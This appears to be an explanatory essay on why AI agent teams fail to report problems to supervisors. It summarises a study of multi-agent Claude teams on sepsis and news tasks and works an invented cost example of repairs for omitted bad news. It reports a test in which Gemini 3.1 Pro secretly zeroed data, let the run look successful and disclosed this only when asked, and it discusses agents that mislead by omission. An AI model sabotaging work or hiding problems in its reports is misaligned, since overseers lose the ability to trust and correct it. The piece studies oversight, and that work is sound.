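Some bad news never reaches the supervisor because no agent treated looking for it as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other was to write a program that recommends news articles. In both tasks, the agents had to trade safety against a business goal because no program could achieve both.

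The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program would treat, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. On the sepsis task, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent with Mythos Preview and about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. These are the estimated gains over the unchanged team, across five models:

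| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, naming a lead improved safety about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. On the news task, a lead alone made no significant difference, and even a lead with a specification closed only about two-thirds of the gap.

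On the sepsis task, teams did not reliably do better when agents reviewed each other's work, even for safety, or when programmers had to report concerns to the manager. A reporting requirement has little effect if agents have no concerns to report, and in unchanged teams an agent noticed that the program was missing sepsis patients in only about 27 percent of runs. Agents often failed to notice because nobody had tested the whole program. Statistically, more testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about three-quarters of the gain from a safety lead. This share is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign those behaviors at random.

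The study used only Claude models and measured the safety of the programs rather than the accuracy of the reports. Still, it describes a cause of unreported bad news that neither longer reports nor honesty training would fix. In a reporting chain, the equivalent remedy would be an agent responsible for making sure the supervisor learns of serious problems, with permission to read every log and change the final report.

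### A supervisor who is 60 percent sure

A supervisor often has to choose a repair before the cause is clear. Suppose missing bad news costs the logistics operation $100,000 a month, and the supervisor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the omissions are innocent compression and a 40 percent chance that they are motivated. The expected total cost of each repair is the cost of the repair itself, plus 60 percent of the harm left if the omissions are innocent and 40 percent of the harm left if they are motivated. The amounts below are invented and are in thousands of dollars a month.

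| Repair | Cost | Harm left if innocent | Harm left if motivated | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Longer reports | 10 | 20 | 90 | 58 |
| Changed reward | 30 | 100 | 20 | 98 |
| Reader's questions and a field for problems | 15 | 35 | 45 | 54 |
| Longer reports and changed reward | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

While the cause is uncertain, the supervisor does better with questions and a field for problems than with longer reports, even though longer reports are the best repair for the more likely cause. Questions and a field for problems are never the best repair once the cause is known, but they never fail badly. Longer reports become the better choice when the supervisor is more than two-thirds sure that the loss is innocent. Changing the reward alone becomes the best choice only when the probability of innocent loss is below about 11 percent.

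Questions help an honest agent choose what to include in a short report. They also constrain an agent with a motive to mislead, which must either disclose the problem or write something that the log contradicts. Anthropic describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment by replacing some of its data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Longer reports also help a little against a motivated agent, because they have fewer accidental gaps, which makes deliberate ones easier to notice.

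With the same figures, a supervisor who knew the cause for certain would have an expected total of $38,000 a month (0.6 × $30,000 + 0.4 × $50,000), which is $16,000 less than the best choice without that knowledge. Real tests are less informative. In the earlier illustration, removing the stake shrank the fidelity gap for 60 percent of motivated agents and 20 percent of others. If the gap shrinks, the chance that the loss is innocent falls to 33 percent, and the supervisor should still choose the questions. If it doesn't shrink, the chance rises to 75 percent, and longer reports become the better choice. Choosing the remedy by the test result lowers the expected total from $54,000 to $50,800 a month, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $3,200 for each month that the supervisor can use the result.
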